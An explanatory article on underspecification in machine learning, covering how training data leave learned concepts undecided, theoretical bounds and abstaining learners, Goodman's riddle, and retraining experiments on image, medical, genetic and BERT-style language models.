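# Underspecification in machine learning and how learned concepts extrapolate

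## How training data can leave a concept undecided

In machine learning, a training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many different models that score about the same on ordinary test data but behave differently on inputs unlike the training data. This matters to anyone who relies on a model for such inputs, such as a hospital that buys a new type of camera, or the developer of an AI system that has learned a prohibition from examples and now faces an action unlike any of them. Statisticians have long known a closely related problem, called lack of identification, in which several values of an unknown quantity fit the observations equally well.

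### Training and testing

In supervised learning, a developer collects inputs with their correct labels, such as photographs of skin with their diagnoses. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters of a model until its outputs closely match the labels. In a neural network, the parameters are numerical weights, often many millions of them. The algorithm changes them in small steps, each meant to lower the average error on a batch of examples. The result is a predictor, a function from inputs to labels or scores.

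A predictor could match its training examples by memorising them, so the developer keeps some labelled examples back and measures accuracy on those, which is called held-out performance. Both sets come from the same source, the training distribution, so held-out performance is good evidence of how the predictor will do on more inputs of the same kinds in the same proportions. It is very weak evidence about off-distribution inputs, the kinds that the source supplies rarely or never. If some kind of input makes up one case in 10,000, a predictor that gets every such case wrong loses 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. That loss is too small to notice on a held-out set of 10,000 examples, where chance alone moves a measured accuracy near 90% by about 0.3 points.

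Let P be the training distribution and R(f) the average error of a predictor f on inputs from P. The near-optimal set contains every predictor that the model can represent and whose R(f) is within some small margin of the best attainable, a margin too small for the held-out test to tell these predictors apart. Training returns one member of this set. Which one it returns depends partly on inductive bias, which is whatever, apart from the data, makes a learner more likely to return one fitting predictor than another. The network's architecture and the algorithm that adjusts the weights both contribute to this bias. The result also depends on chance through the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples.

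D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define a machine learning pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. They call a pipeline underspecified when it "can return many distinct predictors with equivalently strong test performance". The 2020 version of the paper has nearly the same wording but specifies held-out performance in the training domain. In both versions, underspecification is a property of the pipeline. A single predictor from an underspecified pipeline may be excellent in use, but the developer's tests gave no assurance that it would be. Two networks with different weights are not distinct in this sense if they compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections is harmless because every output stays the same.

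D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements that practitioners have in mind and those that the pipeline enforces. A practitioner may want a classifier that works equally well for all skin types. If the pipeline checks only overall accuracy on randomly held-out photographs, whether it returns such a classifier can depend on a choice as arbitrary as the random seed. D'Amour (2021) connects this with what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon Effect, in which many different models describe the same data about equally well.

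*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a toy data set whose labels fit two different rules. The training set has 4,000 images, half with a star and half with a moon. Every star lies in the top right or bottom left quarter of the canvas, and every moon in the top left or bottom right. Shape and position are completely correlated, so the labels fit a rule about either one equally well and cannot show which the developer meant. In a second set of images, both shapes can appear anywhere on the canvas. A predictor that has learned shape would get all of these right, and one that has learned position would be right about half the time. Held-out images from the original source could not have separated the two predictors. The experimenters trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on the task. Comparing these is a natural way to study inductive bias, because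 a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every place in the image, while a fully connected network has separate weights for each place.

### Two causes of failure

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish failures caused by underspecification from what they call structural failures. One of their examples involves ink marks on skin. Suppose that clinicians draw a mark beside most of the lesions that worry them. The ink then carries real information about the diagnosis beyond what the lesion shows, so a predictor that uses both will beat one that uses only the lesion on held-out photographs. A developer who selects for held-out accuracy will therefore favor a predictor that relies on ink, and it will do badly in a clinic where nobody draws on patients. The predictor that the clinic needed was never in the near-optimal set, because it scored measurably worse on the held-out photographs,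 which were the only test.

Suppose instead that ink appears beside every malignant lesion and no harmless one, and that the lesion's appearance also always settles the diagnosis. Ink then adds no information beyond the lesion's appearance. A predictor that ignores ink can reach the same held-out score as one that uses only ink, so both are in the near-optimal set. If training returns the ink-only predictor, the clinic suffers much the same harm as before, but this time because the data failed to rule out the wrong feature rather than because they favoured it.

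The two cases need different remedies. In the structural case, a developer who wants the right predictor has to accept lower held-out accuracy or change the data. In the underspecified case, the right predictor is as accurate on held-out data as the others, so the developer needs another test or more information to identify it. Real data sets often mix the two cases, which are hard to tell apart when a misleading feature improves accuracy by less than the held-out test can measure.

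The two causes should also have different effects when training is repeated. If structural mismatch were the only problem, two predictors trained identically except for the seed should show the same defect, because relying on the ink improves accuracy for both. Only underspecification would lead us to expect them to fail in different ways, so D'Amour and colleagues used differences between seeds as their main evidence. When runs with similar held-out scores differ greatly on some kind of input, the training procedure has left the behaviour there open. Agreement between runs does not show that the data settled the behaviour, however, because a strong inductive bias can lead every run to the same near-optimal predictor, which may be the wrong one.

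### An epidemic with two futures

Neural networks are hard to inspect, and D'Amour and colleagues also work through a model small enough to solve on paper, the SIR model of epidemics. It divides a population into susceptible, infectious and removed people, with shares s, i and r that add up to one. Infectious people infect susceptible ones at a rate β per day and stay infectious for D days on average, so that

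ds/dt = −βsi, di/dt = βsi − i/D, dr/dt = i/D.

At the start of an outbreak, almost everyone is susceptible and s is close to 1. The middle equation then reduces to di/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)i, so i grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference but very little else. Schaback (2020) points out in *On COVID-19 Modelling* that the doubling time reported in newspapers depends only on the difference, so it cannot be used to calculate the basic reproduction number R0 = βD, the average number of people one infectious person infects when everyone else is susceptible.

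The later course of the epidemic depends on R0. Dividing the first equation by the third gives ds/dr = −R0s, and hence s = e^(−R0·r) if the outbreak starts with nearly everyone susceptible. Infections peak when di/dt = 0, which happens when s has fallen to 1/R0. At that moment r = (ln R0)/R0, and since the shares add up to one, the infectious share at the peak is

1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0.

*Dynamics of Multi-stage Infections on Networks* gives the same expression as the standard result for the SIR model. The same relation gives the share of people who ever catch the disease, r, which solves 1 − r = e^(−R0·r). Two pairs of parameters with the same early growth then give the following results.

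| | Slow disease | Quick disease |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β | 0.4 per day | 2.3 per day |
| Infectious period D | 10 days | half a day |
| Early growth, β − 1/D | 0.3 per day | 0.3 per day |
| R0 = βD | 4 | 1.15 |
| Infectious at the peak | about 40% | about 0.9% |
| Ever infected | about 98% | about 25% |

In both cases the number of infectious people doubles roughly every 2.3 days at first. If an analyst held back every third day of the early counts as a test set, both pairs would fit it. Yet if one infectious person in twenty needs a hospital bed, the slow disease requires beds for 2% of the population at its peak, and the quick one for fewer than one person in 2,000. If cutting contacts halves β, the slow disease keeps growing, at 0.1 per day, while the quick one declines rapidly.

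In principle, exact counts would be enough to recover both parameters, because the two curves differ very slightly from the first day, when the number of susceptible people starts to fall. But real counts contain noise. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) simulated an outbreak in a population of ten million with a true R0 of 3, added random error to the daily counts and estimated the parameters afresh in 1,000 repetitions. The estimates fell along a line on which β − 1/D hardly varied, while the implied R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data ran until over half the population had been infected. The exact range deserves little weight, because the noise was heavy, with a standard deviation of about 32,000 cases a day, and they chose its size for illustration. They also show analytically that the direction of the ambiguity follows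 from the equations.

More data of the same kind may help little. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) reports simulations in which raising the number of observations from 10 to 40 did little to narrow the estimates of β or R0 when all of them came from before the peak. Later observations helped considerably. Knowledge from other sources also helps. A clinician who follows patients to find out how long they stay infectious measures D directly, and β can then be calculated from the growth rate. An epidemiologist might reject an infectious period of half a day, but would do so on medical grounds rather than from the case counts.

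The SIR model is easy to analyze because its equations are known and it has only two unknown numbers. An analyst can work out exactly which combination of those numbers the data don't determine. For a large neural network, nobody has a list of the parameter combinations that the training data leave undetermined.

### The intrusion example

Training data can leave the same gap in a concept. Suppose a developer uses labelled cases to teach an AI system not to intrude into private space. The intrusions include a burglar who searches a bedroom, and a letting agent who enters a tenant's flat without asking and photographs the letters on the desk. The permitted cases include a courier who leaves a parcel at the gate, as the resident requested, and a surveyor who measures a house from the street with the owner's agreement. In every labelled intrusion, someone crosses a physical boundary, lacks permission,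 and exposes somebody's private life. All three features are absent from every permitted case.

Then the system has the chance to use a device that picks up radio signals through a wall and reconstructs how the people on the other side move about their home. Nobody has given permission, but the device stands in the street, so nobody physically crosses a boundary.

The constraint concept determines whether a prohibition covers an action such as this one. Several hypotheses about that concept fit all the labels. The device is allowed if the system has learned that intrusion means crossing a boundary, but forbidden if it has learned that intrusion means acting without permission, or that it means exposing private life. Many combinations of these features also fit, such as a rule that requires both a crossing and a lack of permission, which allows the device. All of these hypotheses also get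 a perfect score on held-out cases from the same source, because those cases, like the training cases, have either all three features or none.

An additional label would settle the matter only if it came from the right kind of case. For example, the developer might label as permitted a visit by an invited guest who sees the family at dinner. The guest crosses a boundary and learns something about private life, but has permission, so the label rules out "crossing" and "exposure" as complete accounts of intrusion. It does not rule out "lack of permission" or "crossing without permission", which still classify the device differently.

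Many readers will feel that the device is plainly an intrusion. They may be right about what the developer meant, but their judgment comes from their understanding of what privacy is for, not from the labels. Pretraining on a large amount of human writing might give a network something similar. If so, the network's inductive bias determines how it treats the device, and that bias may or may not match the developer's intention.

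The example is a case of underspecification because it stipulates a complete correlation. It would be a case of structural failure if the labelers had seen some radio devices and marked them as permitted, out of haste or because no one had gone inside. A predictor that used only boundaries would then score better than one that matched what the developer wanted, and repeated training would tend to produce the same mistake.

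Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in their position paper *You Are What You Eat* that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want of them, is broadly exposed to this problem. They say most current methods work by shaping the training data, with developers either fine-tuning a model on chosen examples or training it on human preferences between outputs. Two networks can perform equally well on such data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and may then behave differently in new situations. The researchers do not measure how often this happens to prohibitions in practice. But their premise applies directly to the radio device, because a developer who inspects only the labels and the held-out score cannot tell which of the surviving hypotheses the system has learned.

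## What training data can guarantee about new situations

Labelled examples rule out every hypothesis that gets any of them wrong. The remaining hypotheses form the version space, which *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines as all hypotheses in a class that classify the training sample correctly. The class contains every rule the learner can return, so the version space depends on the learner as well as the data. It resembles the near-optimal set, except that its members must fit the training examples perfectly.

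An input lies in the region of disagreement if two hypotheses in the version space label it differently. For any input outside that region, the training data determine the correct label, provided the hypothesis class contains the right rule. The learner's labels inside the region depend on its inductive bias or on chance.

### Counting the rules in the intrusion example

Suppose the learner describes each act only by the three yes/no features of the intrusion example: crossing, lack of permission and exposure. These features can combine in eight patterns. A rule marks each pattern as forbidden or permitted, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. The training cases show only that the pattern with all three features is forbidden and the pattern with none is permitted. The other six patterns could each be marked either way, so 2^6 = 64 rules remain in the version space.

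All six unseen patterns, including the radio device, lie in the region of disagreement, and on each of them 32 of the 64 rules forbid the act. A thousand more examples of burglars and couriers would eliminate none of the rules, because all 64 already classify those cases correctly. A label for the invited dinner guest would eliminate half of the rules. The remaining 32 would still split 16 to 16 on the device, because when every rule is possible, a label for one pattern carries no information about any other.

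Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) give the same kind of count for causal models in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. If m combinations of causes are missing from noise-free data, 2^m models fit the data. Some of the missing combinations are merely rare, and a larger sample will eventually include them. Others never occur in the source, so no amount of data from it will rule out models that differ only on those combinations.

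### A bound on the error after a change of distribution

The target distribution is the source of the inputs that a predictor meets in use. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a predictor can do there. For every hypothesis h in a class H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ.

Here ε_T(h) is the error of h on the target distribution, and ε_S(h) is its error on the training, or source, distribution. The HΔH divergence, d_HΔH, compares the two distributions by how often pairs of hypotheses in H disagree on them. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs, between the share of source inputs and the share of target inputs on which the pair disagrees. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single hypothesis in H achieves.

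To prove the bound, let h* be the hypothesis with the lowest joint error, λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*). On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities shows that ε_T(h) is at most ε_S(h) + λ plus half the divergence.

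Now let H contain just two rules, "crossing a boundary" and "lack of permission", which agree on every training input. Suppose 30% of target inputs are radio devices, on which the rules disagree, and the rest are of the familiar kinds. The mix rate, which is the share of target inputs on which the candidate concepts disagree, is then 0.3. Suppose also that the developer meant lack of permission. The crossing rule has a source error of 0, half the divergence is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3, and λ is 0 because the permission rule is right everywhere. The bound is therefore 0.3. The crossing rule's target error equals this bound because it wrongly permits every radio device. The permission rule makes no errors but has the same bound, so the bound doesn't help a developer choose between them.

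Labelled training data are enough to estimate the source error, and unlabelled inputs from both distributions are enough to estimate the divergence, but estimating λ requires target labels. Suppose, for example, that half of the radio devices point at empty homes, where they expose nobody's private life. If the developer meant lack of permission, λ is still 0. If the developer meant exposure, the crossing rule misclassifies the devices pointed at occupied homes, and the permission rule misclassifies those pointed at empty ones. Each rule has a target error of 0.15, so λ is 0.15 and the bound rises to 0.45. The unlabelled inputs are the same in both cases.

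Ben-David and colleagues generally expect λ to be small where adaptation is worth trying, which is reasonable for tasks such as spam filtering, where users broadly agree on the labels. The divergence can still make the bound useless. If a system encountered only radio devices, the two rules would disagree on every input and the bound would be 1, which every predictor satisfies. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) also notes that computing the divergence can take exponential time, even for halfspaces, the simple classifiers that divide the inputs with a flat boundary.

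### Learners that abstain

A learner can guarantee more if it is allowed to abstain. El-Yaniv and Wiener study a strategy that picks any rule from the version space and abstains on every input in the region of disagreement. If the class contains the true rule, this strategy never makes an error, because the true rule is also in the version space and so agrees with the chosen rule on every input the learner classifies. No other strategy can guarantee zero error and classify more inputs, because it would have to answer where two rules in the version space disagree, and its answer could contradict the true rule.

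The price is coverage, the share of inputs that the learner accepts. For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the coverage after m training examples is at least

1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m,

where N is the number of rules or the number of possible inputs, whichever is smaller. With eight patterns, 1,000 training cases and δ = 0.05, this comes to 99.1%. But the theorem measures coverage on the training distribution. In the intrusion example the learner accepts burglars and couriers and rejects all six other patterns, so if it met only radio devices its coverage would be zero.

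Coverage can fall to zero even when the distribution doesn't change. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case in which the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true rule is a straight line between them. However many points the learner has seen, for any new point on an arc there is a line that fits all the earlier points but mislabels the new one, so the learner rejects every new point. This is a worst case. They also prove that for inputs from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, coverage is substantial once the sample is large enough.

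In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) accept some error in exchange for a guarantee that holds for any target distribution. Their algorithm, Rejectron, needs n labelled training examples and n unlabelled target inputs. It trains an ordinary classifier h, then searches the class for another classifier that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on as many target inputs as possible. It rejects every input on which the two differ, and repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the target inputs. Methods that train neural networks to disagree use a similar search.

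With a suitable ε, and with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most a share ε of inputs from the training distribution, and at most 2ε of target inputs are ones that it both accepts and misclassifies. The value of ε is

√(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n,

where d, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For the 256 rules of the intrusion example, d is 8. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 26%, which guarantees almost nothing. It takes about a million labelled and a million unlabelled examples to bring ε down to 3%.

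The guarantee assumes that the class contains the true rule, that this rule is the same in training and in use, that the developer has a sample of the target inputs, and that the algorithm can find the best-fitting member of the class. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average error over target inputs, so rare errors can remain, including serious ones. For example, if radio devices make up one target input in 1,000, a rival that differs from h only on devices falls below a threshold of 3%, and Rejectron may stop without rejecting them.

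The guarantee also does not limit how often Rejectron abstains in use. Goldwasser and colleagues show that its rejection rate on the target is at most its rejection rate in training plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and target distributions give to any one set of inputs. When the distributions have no inputs in common, this distance is 1, so the learner may reject everything. The group's experiments with handwritten letters used a milder change, training on lower-case letters and testing on an equal mix of lower and upper case. SelectiveNet, an existing network that abstains without looking at target inputs, rejected 46% of the mixed letters and had an error rate under 1%. But when the team found letters that a classifier got wrong and repeated them thousands of times with one pixel slightly changed, SelectiveNet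 accepted and misclassified them. A learner needs access to some target inputs to detect such a cluster.

Klivans and colleagues consider a learner that can reject the whole target sample but not individual inputs. They prove that, when nothing is known about the training distribution, this is computationally no easier than rejecting individual inputs. For halfspaces, an efficient learner of either kind would also solve a learning problem that has been open for decades. A learner that can query labels for inputs it chooses avoids this difficulty for halfspaces.

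An AI agent takes many actions in sequence, and one mistake can lead it into situations its training never covered. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) adapts Rejectron to agents that imitate an expert. The agent has full demonstrations from one environment but only a record of the situations the expert encountered in another. It follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and stops as soon as any of a small set of other policies that also fit them would act differently. If the expert encounters entirely different situations in the two environments, even infinitely many demonstrations do not determine the right actions in the new one, and the agent has to stop. The guarantee covers only the agent's performance before it stops, so a developer must check separately that stopping is safe, which it may not be for a car in moving traffic.

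### Goodman's riddle

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty for inductive reasoning in general. A stone is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Before that date, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second statement implies that any emerald not examined by the date is blue.

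David Hume had argued that past regularities cannot by themselves justify predictions. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) explains that Goodman accepted this and asked why people treat one statement as a legitimate conjecture but reject another with the same support. Predicates that support such conjectures are called projectible. In the intrusion example, one of the 64 rules resembles grue. It forbids an act with exactly one or three of the features and permits an act with none or two. This rule fits every label and permits the radio device.

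Goodman argued that what counts as simple depends on the language, so "green" isn't simpler than "grue" merely because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses this point. Suppose "bleen" is defined like "grue" but with the colours exchanged. People whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". They would call a stone green if it is grue and somebody examines it before that date, or if it is bleen and nobody does.

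Goodman's solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in predictions far more often than "grue", and he held that this history makes "green" projectible. His answer describes which conjectures people accept, but it gives no independent reason to expect predictions that use entrenched words to come true. Entrenchment counts against the rule about odd numbers of features, but it doesn't settle the case of the radio device, because "crossing", "permission" and "privacy" are all well-established words, and rules built from them give different results for the device.

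A neural network may not share the human history of using particular concepts. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that image classifiers rely partly on features that people cannot understand, and raises the possibility that these networks start with a different standard of similarity than people do.

### Whether the count exaggerates the problem

Counting the odd-number rule equally with "lack of permission" makes the data look less informative than they are, because no sensible learner would return the odd-number rule. A learner that gave all 64 rules equal weight could not generalise to a new pattern. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, cited in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024), all statistical learners without prior knowledge generalise equally well on average over every possible distribution.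 Any learner that does well on new patterns therefore does so because of its preferences among rules as well as its data.

In the intrusion example, a moderate preference of this kind would allow only consistent rules, meaning that adding one of the three features to a forbidden act never makes it permitted. A much stronger preference would allow only rules that use a single feature.

| Rules that the learner can return | Fit the original labels | Forbid / permit the device | Left after the guest's label | Patterns still undecided |
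|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | 64 | 32 / 32 | 32 | 5 |
| Consistent rules | 18 | 13 / 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Single-feature rules | 3 | 2 / 1 | 1 | 0 |

Before the learner sees the guest's label, all six unseen patterns are in the region of disagreement in every row. Even the three single-feature rules disagree on each of them, because each pattern has one feature present and another absent. An abstaining learner would therefore reject exactly the same inputs with three rules as with 64. The stronger preference makes the next label more informative, since with single-feature rules the guest's label alone settles every case.

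The preference helps only if it is right. Suppose the developer meant "crossing without permission", which permits the device. A learner restricted to single features cannot represent this rule. After the guest's label, the only rule it has left is "lack of permission", so it forbids the device instead of abstaining. The zero-error guarantee no longer holds because the class does not contain the true rule, and nothing in the labels so far shows this.

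Real learners usually favour some rules without excluding the others. Suppose that training returns the permission rule with probability 0.95 and the crossing rule otherwise, with a mix rate of 30%. The expected target error is 1.5% if the developer meant permission and 28.5% if the developer meant crossing. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a general form of this result for their causal models. For any learner, there is some model that fits the data and that, if it were true, would give the learner an expected error of at least half the largest disagreement between any two models that fit. The learner sees the same data whichever of those two models is true, so its expected errors in the two cases must add up to at least the rate at which the models disagree. In the two-rule example, the minimum is 15%. It depends on how far the two surviving rules disagree, so ruling out the other 62 would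 not lower it.

This describes the worst case, and a network's inductive biases might still favour the intended concept. They did not in one test by Khanzadeh and colleagues, who trained convolutional networks on 60,000 images of three coloured digits in which the ink's hue tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels in 26% of cases. Hue-based labels differ from shape-based labels at the same rate, which is consistent with the networks having learned hue, but the matching rates do not prove that the errors fall on the same images.

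## Experiments that train the same model many times

Researchers train the same model repeatedly with different seeds and compare the resulting predictors on off-distribution inputs. They do this to study how often a real training procedure returns different rules, which counting the rules that fit a data set doesn't show.

### The retraining protocol

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues turn this idea into a protocol. They train several predictors, making a small change to the pipeline each time, usually a new seed. They confirm that the held-out scores are nearly equal, so all the predictors count as near-optimal. Then they run stress tests, which evaluate behaviour that held-out data do not test. Some stress tests score a predictor separately on subgroups, such as patients with different skin types, and others use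 inputs from a changed source, such as a new camera. Contrastive tests change one detail of an input, such as the gender of a person in a sentence, and check whether the output differs.

Differences in stress-test scores between runs are evidence of underspecification only if some other explanations are ruled out, so the group makes three checks. The first is whether the spread in stress-test scores is large compared with the spread in held-out scores, or with the gaps between different kinds of model. The second is whether the runs that score best on held-out data also score best on the stress test, in which case the runs would simply differ in quality. The group tests for this with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly and near 0 when they are unrelated. The third is whether the differences are systematic, meaning that the predictors treat some kind of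 input differently rather than making scattered errors.

A developer who trained 50 predictors on the burglar and courier cases might find that 30 of them forbid the radio device and 20 permit it. The developer would learn less from 50 identical answers, because changing the seed reaches only part of the near-optimal set. D'Amour and colleagues call their method a conservative indicator for this reason. Fewer runs are also more likely to miss a disagreement. If one training run in 20 permits the device, all the runs will forbid it about 8% of the time with 50 runs and about 77% of the time with five.

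### Images, cameras and genes

The group's largest image experiment used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, that differed only in the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger image collection. The BiT copies all started from the same pretrained weights but differed in the fine-tuning seed and in how the experimenters set the new layer's initial weights. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in percentage points.

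| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the spread in scores across copies was more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one in seven pairs of copies would differ by 5 points or more on pixelated images. The spread depends heavily on the type of damage, and the copies score almost the same on images with altered brightness. Using more data and a larger network, as BiT does, did not remove the effect. BiT varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast, although ResNet-50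 recognised so few of the altered-contrast images that its scores had little room to vary.

ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Accuracy on it barely changed from one ResNet-50 copy to the next, but an average pair of copies disagreed on 51% of its images, compared with 16% of ImageNet images, or 25% when the comparison includes only the ImageNet classes that also appear in ObjectNet. Lower accuracy on ObjectNet explains part of this increase, because networks that are often wrong can be wrong in different ways. But a permutation test also found that the copies' ObjectNet accuracies varied more than they would if errors were distributed randomly among the copies (p = 0.002). Random errors were enough to explain the variation in ImageNet accuracy.

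The medical experiments are smaller. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the initial weights at the fine-tuning stage, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a healthy one, varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Scores on small sets are noisier, and the new camera supplied only 287 images against 3,712 in the standard test, but the difference in spread was larger than the difference in size would explain (p = 0.007). The relationship between predicted probabilities and actual disease rates was nearly the same for two of the copies on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one, so a hospital that bought one of them could not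 have learned from the standard test which behaviour it would get.

The evidence from a similar network for skin conditions is weaker. Its ten copies varied noticeably more than chance would explain on only one skin type (p = 0.03), and the researchers call this analysis exploratory because they examined several skin types.

In their genetics experiment, D'Amour and colleagues varied the choice of input features instead of the seed. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Many variants are so strongly correlated that it is hard to tell from the data which one affects the trait, so analysts usually group them into clusters and use one representative from each. The researchers built 1,000 scores for the pressure inside the eye by choosing different representatives. The scores did about equally well on held-out British participants in the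 UK Biobank, a large medical database, but varied much more on participants whom the researchers classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135. The representatives chosen by a standard software tool did slightly better than the others on the British participants and no better on the non-British participants.

This result resembles the intrusion example, where the correlation is complete. Two variants that nearly always occur together in one population are interchangeable there, but a variant that only accompanies the causal one may not do so in another population.

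### Language models with matching test scores

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Developers pretrain it on a large body of text and then fine-tune it on labelled examples of a task. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times per task, which gave 100 predictors for each task. One task was to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to, and all the predictors scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on it. The stress test used sentences that identify one of the two people by occupation, and measured how closely a predictor's choice followed the share of women in that occupation.

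The correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so the seed mattered about as much as the type of model. On a second task, judging how similar two sentences are, the correlations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. In both tasks, predictors with weak gender shortcuts were about as accurate on the test set as those with strong ones. Predictors that shared a pretraining run tended to have similar shortcuts, especially on the pronoun task, so fine-tuning had not erased the differences between pretraining runs.

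McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found a much larger effect with the smaller version of BERT. They fine-tuned 100 copies from the same pretrained weights to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. Accuracy on held-out data ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average.

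The stress test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This shortcut fails when the subject and object are swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A copy that scored 0% always answered as the shortcut predicts. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best copy was only somewhat better than chance. The copies were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS, and the variation was concentrated in the sixth, which contains word-overlap examples where the shortcut fails.

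In earlier experiments of this kind, researchers mostly used artificial training sets designed to leave out certain examples, whereas McCoy and colleagues used an ordinary collection of natural sentences. They suggest that the copies of the model diverged because many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and a network's inductive bias is too weak to favour one.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, examined whether these copies also compute their answers differently. They took the ten best and ten worst copies on the word-overlap examples and joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another. Joining two copies early in the network lost almost no accuracy on ordinary held-out sentences. When they were joined after about three quarters of the layers, combining a good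 copy with a poor one clearly lowered accuracy, while combining two good or two poor copies barely changed it. A statistical comparison of the layers' activity also showed the difference in these later layers.

This is good evidence that the spread is systematic, because scattered errors would not make copies with similar stress-test scores interchangeable and copies with different scores incompatible. But Brown and colleagues compared copies from the extremes, so their result does not show that all 100 copies fall into two distinct groups.

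### Seed studies from 2025 and 2026

The larger version of BERT has 340 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Pretraining a modern language model dozens of times is too expensive for most researchers, so recent studies use small models, few seeds, or models that others have pretrained.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, assembled ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Within each size, the runs differed in their initial weights and in the order of the data. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was largely stable. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and both had shown sudden jumps in error during training.

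Agreement on individual questions, measured with Cohen's κ, was much weaker. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Between runs, it peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. If a test has four equally common answers, a κ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Some of this disagreement is probably guesswork, because these models are small and often can't answer the questions reliably. Measures of gender bias also varied widely between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to unreliable tests rather than to real differences in bias. The gender tests on BERT may be unreliable too, but that alone would not explain why predictors from the same pretraining run had similar shortcuts.

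Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that training runs can split into clusters. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, one group of runs could add the longer numbers and another mostly failed, with few in between, so an average score describes neither group. Once networks were large enough to learn the task at all, the share of successful runs rose gradually with size. The researchers also checked whether strict scoring had created the split, since a single wrong digit makes the whole sum wrong. The two clusters remained when they scored each answer by the model's largest error on any one symbol, which varies continuously.

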